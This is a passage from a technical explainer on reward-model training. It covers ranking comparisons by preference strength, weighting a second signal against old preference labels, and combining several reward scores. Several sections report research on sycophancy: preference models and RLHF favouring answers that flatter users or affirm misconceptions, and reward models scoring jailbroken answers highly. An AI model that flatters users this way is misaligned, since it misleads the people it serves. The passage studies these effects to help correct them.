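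### Ranking comparisons by strength

All these methods convert seconds into reward differences, so they depend on the conversion being right. Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the times. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, without assuming how much stronger. It has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing throughout each group, for example by annotator.
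2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. For response times, this means fastest first.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings likely under the Plackett–Luce model.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the top item, then the next from those that remain, and so on. The probability of picking an item with score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all items not yet picked. In ResponseRank, each item is a whole comparison, and its score is the reward model's output for the preferred answer minus its output for the rejected one.

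Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with four comparisons by one annotator. The last column follows from the formula.

| Comparison | Response time | Reward model's gap | Chance of being picked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Anchor | – | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the chances gives the whole ranking a probability of 0.043, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 3.15. Suppose the reward model swapped the first and last gaps, giving 0.5 to the fastest choice and 1.7 to the slowest. It would still score the preferred answer higher in every pair, and the total Bradley–Terry loss would stay at 1.30. But the probability of the ranking would fall to 0.0067, and the ResponseRank loss would rise to 5.00. Training would therefore push the gaps back into the order of the response times.

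The reward model learns the direction of each preference from the anchor. Every comparison should rank above zero, so the ranking becomes less likely when the gap is negative, meaning that the reward model prefers the rejected answer.

Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so we can't rank one above the other by response time. During training, ResponseRank splits a group with ties into smaller rankings so that no ranking contains tied comparisons.

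If a group contains only one comparison, the ranking consists of that comparison and the anchor. The ranking's probability is exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. A developer can therefore train on old and new data together by putting each older pair that has no strength signal in its own group.

In larger groups, the gaps depend on the order of the comparisons as well as the choices, so they no longer correspond directly to shares of raters. A developer who switches to ResponseRank should recheck the KL penalty and any weight on a second reward, because the scale of the scores may have changed.

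### What happened with simulated times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial items whose true rewards they knew. Each run had 50 training comparisons, divided among five groups with different response speeds. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Noise-free choices and times | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion model |
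|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no times | 77.7 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank | 82.1 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| ResponseRank without grouping by speed | 73.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Direct conversion of times into gaps | 64.2 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

In three simulations, ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% of the comparisons to match the accuracy Bradley–Terry reached with all of them. It needed 83% in the drift-diffusion simulation, which is the most realistic of the three.

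Without grouping, ResponseRank did worse than using no response times, because it treated fast annotators' preferences as strong. Direct conversion had the same problem, but when all groups responded at the same speed and the conversion formula was exactly right, it scored 83.2 in the noise-free simulation, slightly above ResponseRank's 81.5. Shuffled times reduced accuracy by about 9 points compared with using no times.

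### What happened with real annotators

For a test on language, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The dataset also records how long they took. The team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one randomly chosen person's choice as the label for each pair, and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

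| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | – |
| Annotator agreement | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Annotator agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. A clear preference counts as 1 vote and a slight one as 0.5, and the agreement score is the total for one answer minus the total for the other, divided by four. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. The score therefore depends on how strong people said their preferences were as well as how many people chose each answer, although changing the weight of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference.

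When ResponseRank used annotator agreement to measure preference strength, it matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so it used about 2.8 times as many annotations in total. The method makes sense if a developer already collects several judgements per pair, perhaps for quality control. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test whether a developer starting from scratch would get better results by spending the same money on four times as many pairs with one label each.

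Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the four judgements, as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes one way to make such labels, which is to count the votes for each answer and treat a tie as half a vote for each. Three votes for A and one tie give A a target of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Kaufmann and colleagues' two versions of soft labels changed the RewardBench 2 score by +0.5 and −0.4 points, neither of them statistically significant. The ranking loss therefore seems to make better use of the extra judgements than soft labels do.

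A likely reason is that four votes are too few to set an exact target. If 84% of all annotators would choose A, four of them will still be unanimous about half the time. When they are, a soft label sets a target of 100%, which no finite reward gap can reach. A ranking only requires the gap to be wider than the gaps for pairs on which people disagreed more.

The small gain from stated strength (+0.6 points, p = 0.41) may understate how useful these labels can be. A ranking needs both slight and clear preferences, but annotators marked more as slight than as clear, so a third of the comparisons ended up in groups of one and added nothing beyond the ordinary loss. An underestimate is more plausible because NVIDIA's scaled loss benefited from similar labels.

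Stated preference strength seems to be informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. The check leaves out one annotator, keeps the pairs on which all the others chose the same answer, and tests whether stronger preferences among them predict that the omitted annotator will agree. The results support the relevance of strength labels, but they don't establish that the steps between labels are equal or that a label corresponds to a particular probability. This is a reason to use only the order of the labels.

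These results all concern reward model accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only on four simulated control tasks, such as walking and motorway merging, with strength signals calculated from the true reward. ResponseRank gave a higher final reward on three of the four, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Whether the gain from agreement produces a better language model is still unknown.

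### Why real response times didn't help

Ranking by response time did about as badly as ranking at random. MultiPref's times cover the whole annotation task, which also included judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and explaining the choices, so the time spent choosing is only part of the total.

Answer length was another problem because it correlated with response time, at 0.47 for a typical annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement as a stand-in for true preference strength, and its correlation with response time was only −0.05 overall. The correlation strengthened slightly, to −0.08, when they compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. When they also grouped answers by length, it returned to −0.05, probably because people agreed slightly less about longer answers, so length had accounted for part of the weak signal.

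Even when decision time is measured cleanly, it also depends on factors such as fatigue, experience and pay. Annotators may choose slowly because they are thinking carefully about two good answers with different strengths. If they choose quickly because they are careless, ResponseRank would treat the least reliable labels as the strongest preferences. Grouping by annotator corrects for someone who is always fast, but not for someone who stops reading carefully halfway through a session.

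Missing signals do much less harm than misleading ones. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed some of the agreement scores, the advantage on RewardBench 2 shrank gradually and disappeared when about 75% were missing. When they shuffled half of the scores, the reward model did worse than plain Bradley–Terry. Rankings of two comparisons were much more robust to shuffling but gained less from clean scores. A developer who doubts a response time, for instance because the annotator took a break, should therefore leave it out and put that pair in a group of one.

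Simulated response times can show whether a method recovers preference strength when the times carry that signal, and how much noise or variation in speed the method tolerates. Because the simulation builds the signal in, it can't show whether real annotators' times contain it. The MultiPref result is more relevant evidence for language-model data, and it is negative. But it comes from one dataset with a complicated annotation task, so a simpler task might still produce useful times.

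A fair test of response time would time only the choice, before the annotator answers any other questions, and record reading time separately if possible. A developer could collect several judgements on a small sample of pairs and check whether other annotators agree more often with each annotator's faster choices. The developer could also train with shuffled times as a second check. If the real times do no better than the shuffled ones, they aren't worth using.

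## Fitting a new signal to preference data already collected

Developers often add a second signal after collecting preference pairs and training a main reward model on them. The old pairs can show how far annotators' choices already reflect the new signal, and several methods use such pairs to set its weight. But the old pairs record the annotators' preferences, and a developer may want the new signal because those preferences were flawed.

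### Testing what the signal adds

A logistic regression can predict the old labels from two numbers for each pair:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a · d₁ + b · d₂)

Here d₁ is the main reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and d₂ is the same difference in the second signal. If the main reward model is well calibrated and the new signal adds nothing, a will be about 1 and b about 0. The developer should run the regression on pairs held out from reward-model training, because if the reward model has memorised the labels, the regression can't show what the second signal adds.

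Suppose the second signal is a fact check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Among pairs where the main reward model scores both answers equally and exactly one passes, d₁ is 0 and the share of annotators who chose the passing answer is σ(b).

| Share choosing the passing answer | b | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.8 | Annotators valued something that the check detects and the reward model misses |
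| 50% | 0 | The check doesn't help to predict these labels |
| 31% | −0.8 | Between answers with equal scores, annotators preferred the one that fails |

With 1,000 such pairs, an estimate of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.93. With 50 pairs, the interval is 0.2 to 1.4.

If b is positive, the combined reward r + (b/a) · s predicts the old choices better than r alone. Adding the second signal can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a is 1 and the main reward model scores a failing answer 0.5 higher than a passing one. The score gap alone implies that 62% of annotators would choose the failing answer, but adding the signal with b at 0.8 lowers this to 43%.

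A negative b may mean that the fact check is wrong, that annotators missed errors in confident answers, or that the main reward model gives answers that pass the check more credit than annotators did. Only the first is a reason to drop the signal, so someone who can judge the facts should read a sample of the pairs.

A b near zero is also ambiguous:

- The main reward model may have learned the signal already. Refitting without d₁ then gives a clearly positive b.
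- Annotators may not have cared about it, in which case b stays near zero without d₁.
- The two answers in a pair may rarely differ on it. The estimate then has a wide margin of error.
- Some annotators may have liked it and others disliked it. Separate regressions for each group or dataset would show this.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression on those features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the chance that an answer was chosen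 by more than about 6 percentage points.

That regression left out d₁, so it measures what annotators liked, not what a reward model missed. The team reported one combined effect for agreement with stated and implied beliefs because the two features were correlated and separate estimates might have been unreliable. A developer will have the same difficulty separating a from b if the main reward model already tracks the second signal closely.

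A single coefficient can also mix cases that need different treatment. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. The gap was about 10.6 points overall, 14.5 for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral ones. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for answers that agree with users when they are right.

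### Counting the same quality twice

Suppose annotators gave equal weight to helpfulness, h, and safety, s, so that the main reward model learned r = h + s. Adding a separate safety reward with weight w gives

r + w · s = h + (1 + w) · s

Safety has a total weight of 1 + w because the main reward model already includes it with weight 1. Suppose answer A is more helpful than answer B by 1.5 and less safe by 1. The main reward model scores A higher by 0.5. If a developer sets w to 1, intending safety to count as much as helpfulness, the combined reward is higher for B by 0.5. The developer could have detected this double counting with the regression, since b would be near zero with d₁ included and positive without it.

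If the main reward model already gives safety a weight of c, adding a safety reward with weight w makes the total c + w. With w = 1, the total is 2 if c is 1 and 0 if c is −1. Negative values of c are realistic. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a few interpretable features, to find how paired answers differ. They then regressed annotators' choices on each feature, controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. The same safety reward would therefore count safety twice if the main model were trained on HH-RLHF, and partly cancel the main reward if it were trained on Chatbot Arena.

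A developer can estimate c from pairs of answers that differ only in the quality s measures. *BA-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for correcting annotators' biases, uses such pairs because everything else about the two answers cancels when their scores are subtracted. If removing one dangerous step from an answer raises s by 1 and the main reward model's score by 0.6, then c is about 0.6, and a developer who wants a total of 1 would add 0.4. However, it is hard to edit an answer so that only one quality changes, and the reward model may be less reliable on edited text.

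Another remedy comes from robotics. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) splits the reward into a known part, such as a hand-written rule, and a residual learned from preferences. The known part is fixed inside the Bradley–Terry loss, so the residual only has to account for the rest. This prevents double counting as long as the developer uses the sum unchanged. But the residual network also receives the known reward as an input, so it can learn to strengthen or cancel it. The annotators' preferences then determine the known reward's total weight, and changing the weight on the known part afterwards brings back the double counting.

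### Learning the weights from preference pairs

With many signals, the regression has one coefficient for each. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let these coefficients change with the prompt, since safety matters more for a question about poisons than for one about algebra. They built their reward model, ArmoRM, in two stages:

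1. They took an existing 8-billion-parameter preference model, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top to predict ratings for 19 objectives, such as correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets.
2. They trained a small gating network that reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the predicted ratings. Only the gating network and an overall scale were free to change, and the training data were ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

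On RewardBench, with a fifth category given half weight, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the preference model it started from scored 83.6. Most of the improvement came from Chat-Hard (65.1 to 76.8) and Reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). The comparison doesn't show how much the gating contributed, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings that weren't used to train the original model.

Most of the 19 objectives correlated with verbosity, so any combination with non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. To correct this bias before fitting the weights, the team subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each objective to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. They applied this rule without checking whether it improved the fit to the preference pairs.

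A simpler method sets fixed weights without training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the answers in about 70,000 old safety pairs against ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They noticed that rules with widely spread ratings were worse at picking the answer that people had preferred. Their measure of spread is entropy, H, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They therefore set

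weight of rule k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ exp(−H_j / τ), summing over all rules j

with τ = 2. If there were two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 2, their weights would be 0.68 and 0.32.

ENCORE scored 88.5 on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 86.0 for a gating network like the one in ArmoRM and 85.5 for equal weights. Almost all of its advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, which tests questions a model shouldn't answer. ENCORE's accuracy on that task was 91.9, compared with 79.4 for equal weights. With a different starting model, ENCORE beat equal weights by 5.4 points.

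The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than these results. Li and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training gives almost no weight to a rule that doesn't rate preferred answers higher than rejected ones, but they wrongly treat high entropy as equivalent to this. A rule could spread its ratings evenly across the scale and still rate the preferred answer higher every time. ENCORE also gives the largest weight to a rule that every answer satisfies, because its entropy is zero, even though such a rule doesn't distinguish between answers. The method is a heuristic that worked for ten safety rules, so a developer should check the correlation again for a new set of signals.

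Neither method says how uncertain its weights are, which matters if the developer has only a few relevant pairs. Bayesian inference does. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, start from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1, centred here on equal weights. Each choice then updates the distribution through the Bradley–Terry model:

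P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · d / τ)

where w is the list of weights and d the list of differences in the standardised rewards, divided by the largest of them in absolute size. The method estimates τ, which controls how consistently the person follows the rewards, along with w. The team used the average of the resulting distribution to merge the parameters of several models, each trained on a different reward, into one model for each user.

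They tested this on users simulated by language models. After 100 choices per user, the personalised models beat an equal-weight merge in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. But the personalised models won only 28.4%, 44.7% and 43.4%, respectively, against models whose weights came from the same regression without the prior. The prior probably held the weights too close to equal, especially for the summaries, which had 29 rewards.

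The uncertainty estimates are also less informative than they look. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 choices. But intervals from the prior alone had similar widths and coverage, so the choices had narrowed them very little. Collecting more choices won't separate the weight on safety from the weight on politeness if every safer answer is also more polite by the same amount.

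### Why old labels undervalue a correction

Weights fitted to old labels are highest for signals that agree with those labels. If the developer is adding a signal to correct a bias in the labels, the better it corrects the bias, the worse it predicts the labels. For example, if annotators often missed factual errors in confident answers, an accurate fact check could have a b of −0.8. ArmoRM's gating network and the Bayesian method don't allow negative weights, so they would push its weight towards zero. The signal would then look useless, and the developer would miss the negative weight that could have warned them about the data. The unrestricted regression is therefore worth running first.

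More data of the same kind doesn't correct raters' bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stance, so will the reward, even with unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model. Comparing annotators doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two annotators see copies of an answer that differ only in whether they flatter the user, and their log odds of choosing the flattering copy are 0.5 and 0.8. We can tell from the labels that the second annotator leans towards flattery by 0.3 more than the first, but not whether the first is unbiased. *BA-DPO* proves that, in general, labels determine annotators' biases only up to an amount common to all of them.

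Sharma and colleagues generated persuasive answers that agreed with 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a brief correction 95% of the time, though it usually preferred a correction that explained the error. Yet when it picked the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model, it still chose a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced that to about 25%. A truthfulness signal would therefore have helped a lot here, but the labels used to train the preference model would have been a poor guide to how much weight to give it.

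ENCORE avoids part of this problem because it calculates weights from the ratings alone. However, the evidence for its entropy-based weighting is that low-entropy rules agree with human labels, so that evidence also depends on the labels being right.

A developer needs information from outside the old data to decide which labels are wrong. For Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 of their labels. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. One trained after the reversals scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. A developer who prefers to keep the old labels could collect a few hundred new comparisons from people who can be trusted to judge the disputed quality, and fit the second signal's weight to those. The results from simulated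 users suggest that 100 choices can be enough to improve on equal weights.

### When preference datasets conflict

When several old datasets are pooled, the fitted weight depends on how much data each contributes. On invalid moral claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, disfavoured it by 2.3. Movva and colleagues found similar reversals in style. For example, flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A regression on the pooled data could give a coefficient near zero for a quality that one group favours and the other disfavours.

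Goals can also conflict within a dataset. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured this by training a reward model on a whole dataset, then training copies of it further on one goal at a time, such as helpfulness. Their measure was the average squared drop in accuracy on the other goals, with any improvement counted as zero.

| Dataset | Goals | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 |
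| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 11.0 |

Because of the squaring, a score of 85 corresponds to a typical fall of about 9 percentage points, and a score of 11 to about 3. The effect on safety was large with HH-RLHF. Wu and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The HH-RLHF model scored the jailbroken answer higher in 46.2% of pairs. That share rose by 6.2 points after further training on helpfulness and fell by 22.5 points after further training on harmlessness.

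The team built Hummer from UltraFeedback by having GPT-4 choose six goals with little conflict, including accuracy, tone and conciseness, and assigning each pair to the goal on which its answers differed most. Hummer's low score therefore partly reflects the choice of goals. Harmlessness isn't one of the six, so Hummer doesn't show that a dataset can avoid the conflict between helping and refusing, which is usually the important one for a developer with a new safety signal.

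### Old pairs that lack the new label

The regression needs the second signal for both answers in a pair, but old pairs rarely have it. Joint training handles missing signals better. SMORM's two output layers can learn from different prompts, and ResponseRank can put each pair that lacks a strength signal in its own group. Treating a missing rating as zero is a mistake because it creates a false gap between rated and unrated answers.

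Developers can also have a language model label the old pairs, as the ENCORE team did, but a model's errors tend to be in the same direction. *ABC-Align* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features and a "teacher" labels pairs using the true weights plus a fixed error of size μ in a random direction. With μ at 2, the teacher would typically contradict the true reward on about 13% of pairs. Labelling ten times as many pairs wouldn't reduce that figure, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn the teacher's weights, including the error, more precisely.

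A sample of human labels can reveal such errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 items (92%). That rate is reassuring, but the direction of the errors matters more. If the grader had marked flattery as acceptable in all 24 disagreements, it would have been a poor basis for a signal against flattery.

### Answers from older policies

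Old pairs also contain answers from old models, so a second signal that matters for the current policy may hardly vary in them. For example, if an earlier model never refused, its answers can't show how much annotators minded refusals. Movva and colleagues recommend checking which differences a set of answers contains before paying for labels.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a related problem with the main reward model. No reward model fits human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the answers in the data. As the policy changes, it produces different answers, for which a different compromise would be better. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning and weight each old pair by how much likelier the current policy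 is to produce it:

weight = π_now(A) · π_now(B) / (π_old(A) · π_old(B))

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a gold reward model. The reweighting probably accounts for less than half of the gain. To keep the weights stable, the team raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty after each round to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the new penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

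Calculating the weights also requires the probability that the old policy gave each answer. A developer who kept the old model can compute this, but a dataset of answers from many outside models usually doesn't include it. In that case, it is safer to label a small sample of the current policy's answers, which also provides new pairs for rerunning the regression.

### Different people behind the two signals

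The second signal often comes from different people than those who compared the existing response pairs. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, for instance, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks. When the two signals disagree, they may reflect a difference between the groups rather than an error in either signal.

Even the old labels may not represent any one group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how. Suppose 69% of crowdworkers prefer a cautious answer and 69% of users prefer a blunt one. The fitted coefficient on caution is about +0.25 if crowdworkers supply two-thirds of the labels and about −0.25 if users do, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

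Labeling instructions also affect which answers people choose. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, while Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions. To separate such effects from real disagreement between the signals, a developer can have both groups label the same few hundred pairs under the same instructions. If their choices still differ, regression can't determine whose preferences the policy should follow.

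## Adding the scores of separately trained reward models

A developer who trains a second reward model separately, instead of adding its data to the main one, has to turn two scores into one reward. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂

Both models stay as they are, so the developer can change the weights without retraining either.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose r₁ measures helpfulness and r₂ measures safety, with weights of 1 and 3. A 1-point gain in safety then offsets a 3-point loss in helpfulness, whether the answer was dangerous or already very safe.

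A signal's influence on training depends on its weight times its spread across answers to the same prompt. Suppose the main reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across those answers, and a fact check, which gives the share of an answer's claims that are true, has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the fact check accounts for 0.25² / (2² + 0.25²) = 1.5% of the variance in the total. It would need eight times the main model's weight to have as much influence. A score that varies widely between topics but hardly at all between answers to the same prompt has little effect.

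*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training a text-to-speech model, reports a test in which the rewards were added without dividing each by its standard deviation. The sound-quality score, which had the larger spread, rose faster than in a comparison run, and the other reward rose more slowly.

A developer can first put the rewards on a common scale, then adjust their weights by priority. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) started each reward's weight at 1 divided by its standard deviation, estimated on about 5% of the training set, then doubled the weight of the reward for covering the right topics because that mattered most for the task. In the fact-check example, the starting weights would be 0.5 and 4, and a developer who cared twice as much about facts would use 0.5 and 8.

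But equal influence isn't always desirable. A signal's spread may be small because the signal contains little information. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, had a judge model score answers against a list of written criteria. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average scores of answers that met it and answers that didn't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted criteria had very unequal influence. But when they used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly by total score fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gap also enlarges the judge's errors on that criterion. Standardising carries the same risk, so developers should use labelled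 answers to check that a signal's small differences are informative before scaling them up.

Rescaling the scores doesn't determine how much weight each should get. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward weights while training image and video generators and gives the weights to the generator as an input, so a user can choose the trade-off after training.

### What other rules discard

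The rule for combining the scores can matter more than their weights. The table shows invented scores for four answers to one prompt, combined by several rules with equal weights.

| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward model | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Fact check | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | D |
| Add | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | A |
| Standardise, then add | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.37 | −0.27 | C |
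| Rank (4 is best), then add | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Take the minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | D |
| Standardise, then take the minimum | −1.57 | −0.14 | −0.35 | −1.27 | B |
| Multiply | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | C |

Standardising a signal means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This discards the absolute size of the differences between scores, so if the fact-check scores had been ten times closer together, the standardised scores would have been the same.

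Ranking also discards the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The two signals rank these answers in opposite orders, so each answer's ranks add up to 5. But relative to each signal's spread, C's lead over B on the fact check is larger than B's lead over C on the main reward model.

Taking the minimum keeps only the lowest score. With raw scores, the main reward model has no effect in this example, only because the fact check uses smaller numbers.

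Multiplying the scores instead of adding them means that the units no longer matter but the zero point does. Multiplying every fact-check score by 8 multiplies every product by 8, so the ranking stays the same. Adding 10 to all the main reward model's scores makes D the winner, even though it wouldn't change that model's fit to preference pairs.

The argument for multiplying scores is that it favours balanced answers. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two properties. The balanced answer has the highest product, but it can't win a weighted sum with positive weights. If the weights add up to 1, it gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5. *C-MORAL* (2026), which describes a language model for designing molecules, argues against a plain average for this reason, since the average can rise when an easy property improves at the expense of another.

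In practice, the scores have to be positive before they are multiplied. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which covers a system for ranking lists of recommendations, rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 within a group and then applies a small positive floor. Without the floor, the worst answer on either signal would get a combined score of zero, as both A and D would in the table's example.

Taking the minimum has a different justification, which applies when several models score the same quality. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats their scores as a distribution over the true reward, which an adversary can shift towards bad outcomes subject to a penalty. The resulting reward is the mean if the penalty is infinite and the minimum if there is no penalty. In between, for a normal distribution, it is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the minimum therefore amounts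 to assuming that the lowest score is always right. This reasoning doesn't apply to combining a helpfulness score with a safety score, because a gap between them doesn't indicate uncertainty about either quality.

Direct comparisons of these rules show modest differences. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026) picked the best of five generated videos using one score for how well each video matched the text and another for how well its sound was synchronised.

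| Rule | Text match | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | −0.478 | 0.161 |
| Weighted sum | −0.106 | 0.201 |
| Standardise, then add | −0.213 | 0.214 |
| Rescale to 0–1, then add | −0.170 | 0.205 |
| Rank, then add | −0.193 | 0.203 |

Choosing between the weighted sum and standardising mostly traded one score for the other, which changing the weights could also do. Ranking did worse than rescaling on both scores. The team's summary, an average of percentage improvements, is hard to interpret because the text score comes from a preference model with an arbitrary zero. The rise from −0.478 to −0.106 counts as a 78% improvement, but that percentage would change if the zero were elsewhere.

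### The log-sigmoid transformation

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues derive a rule in three steps from a definition of what training should achieve.

1. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt.
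2. Aim for a policy that gives the answers the starting model would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer is then proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y). Raising the second factor to the power 1/β controls how strongly training favours good answers.
3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u / β). This matches the target if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y).

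The transformed reward is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

With two properties, the aim becomes an answer that is good on both. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Adding transformed scores is thus a form of multiplying, and the reference answers set the zero points. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers that have equal raw totals.

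| | Balanced answer | Uneven answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on each property | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the reference | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

Training on the transformed sum with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the uneven one by exp(0.60), or about 1.8. With β = 0.5, the factor would be about 3.3.

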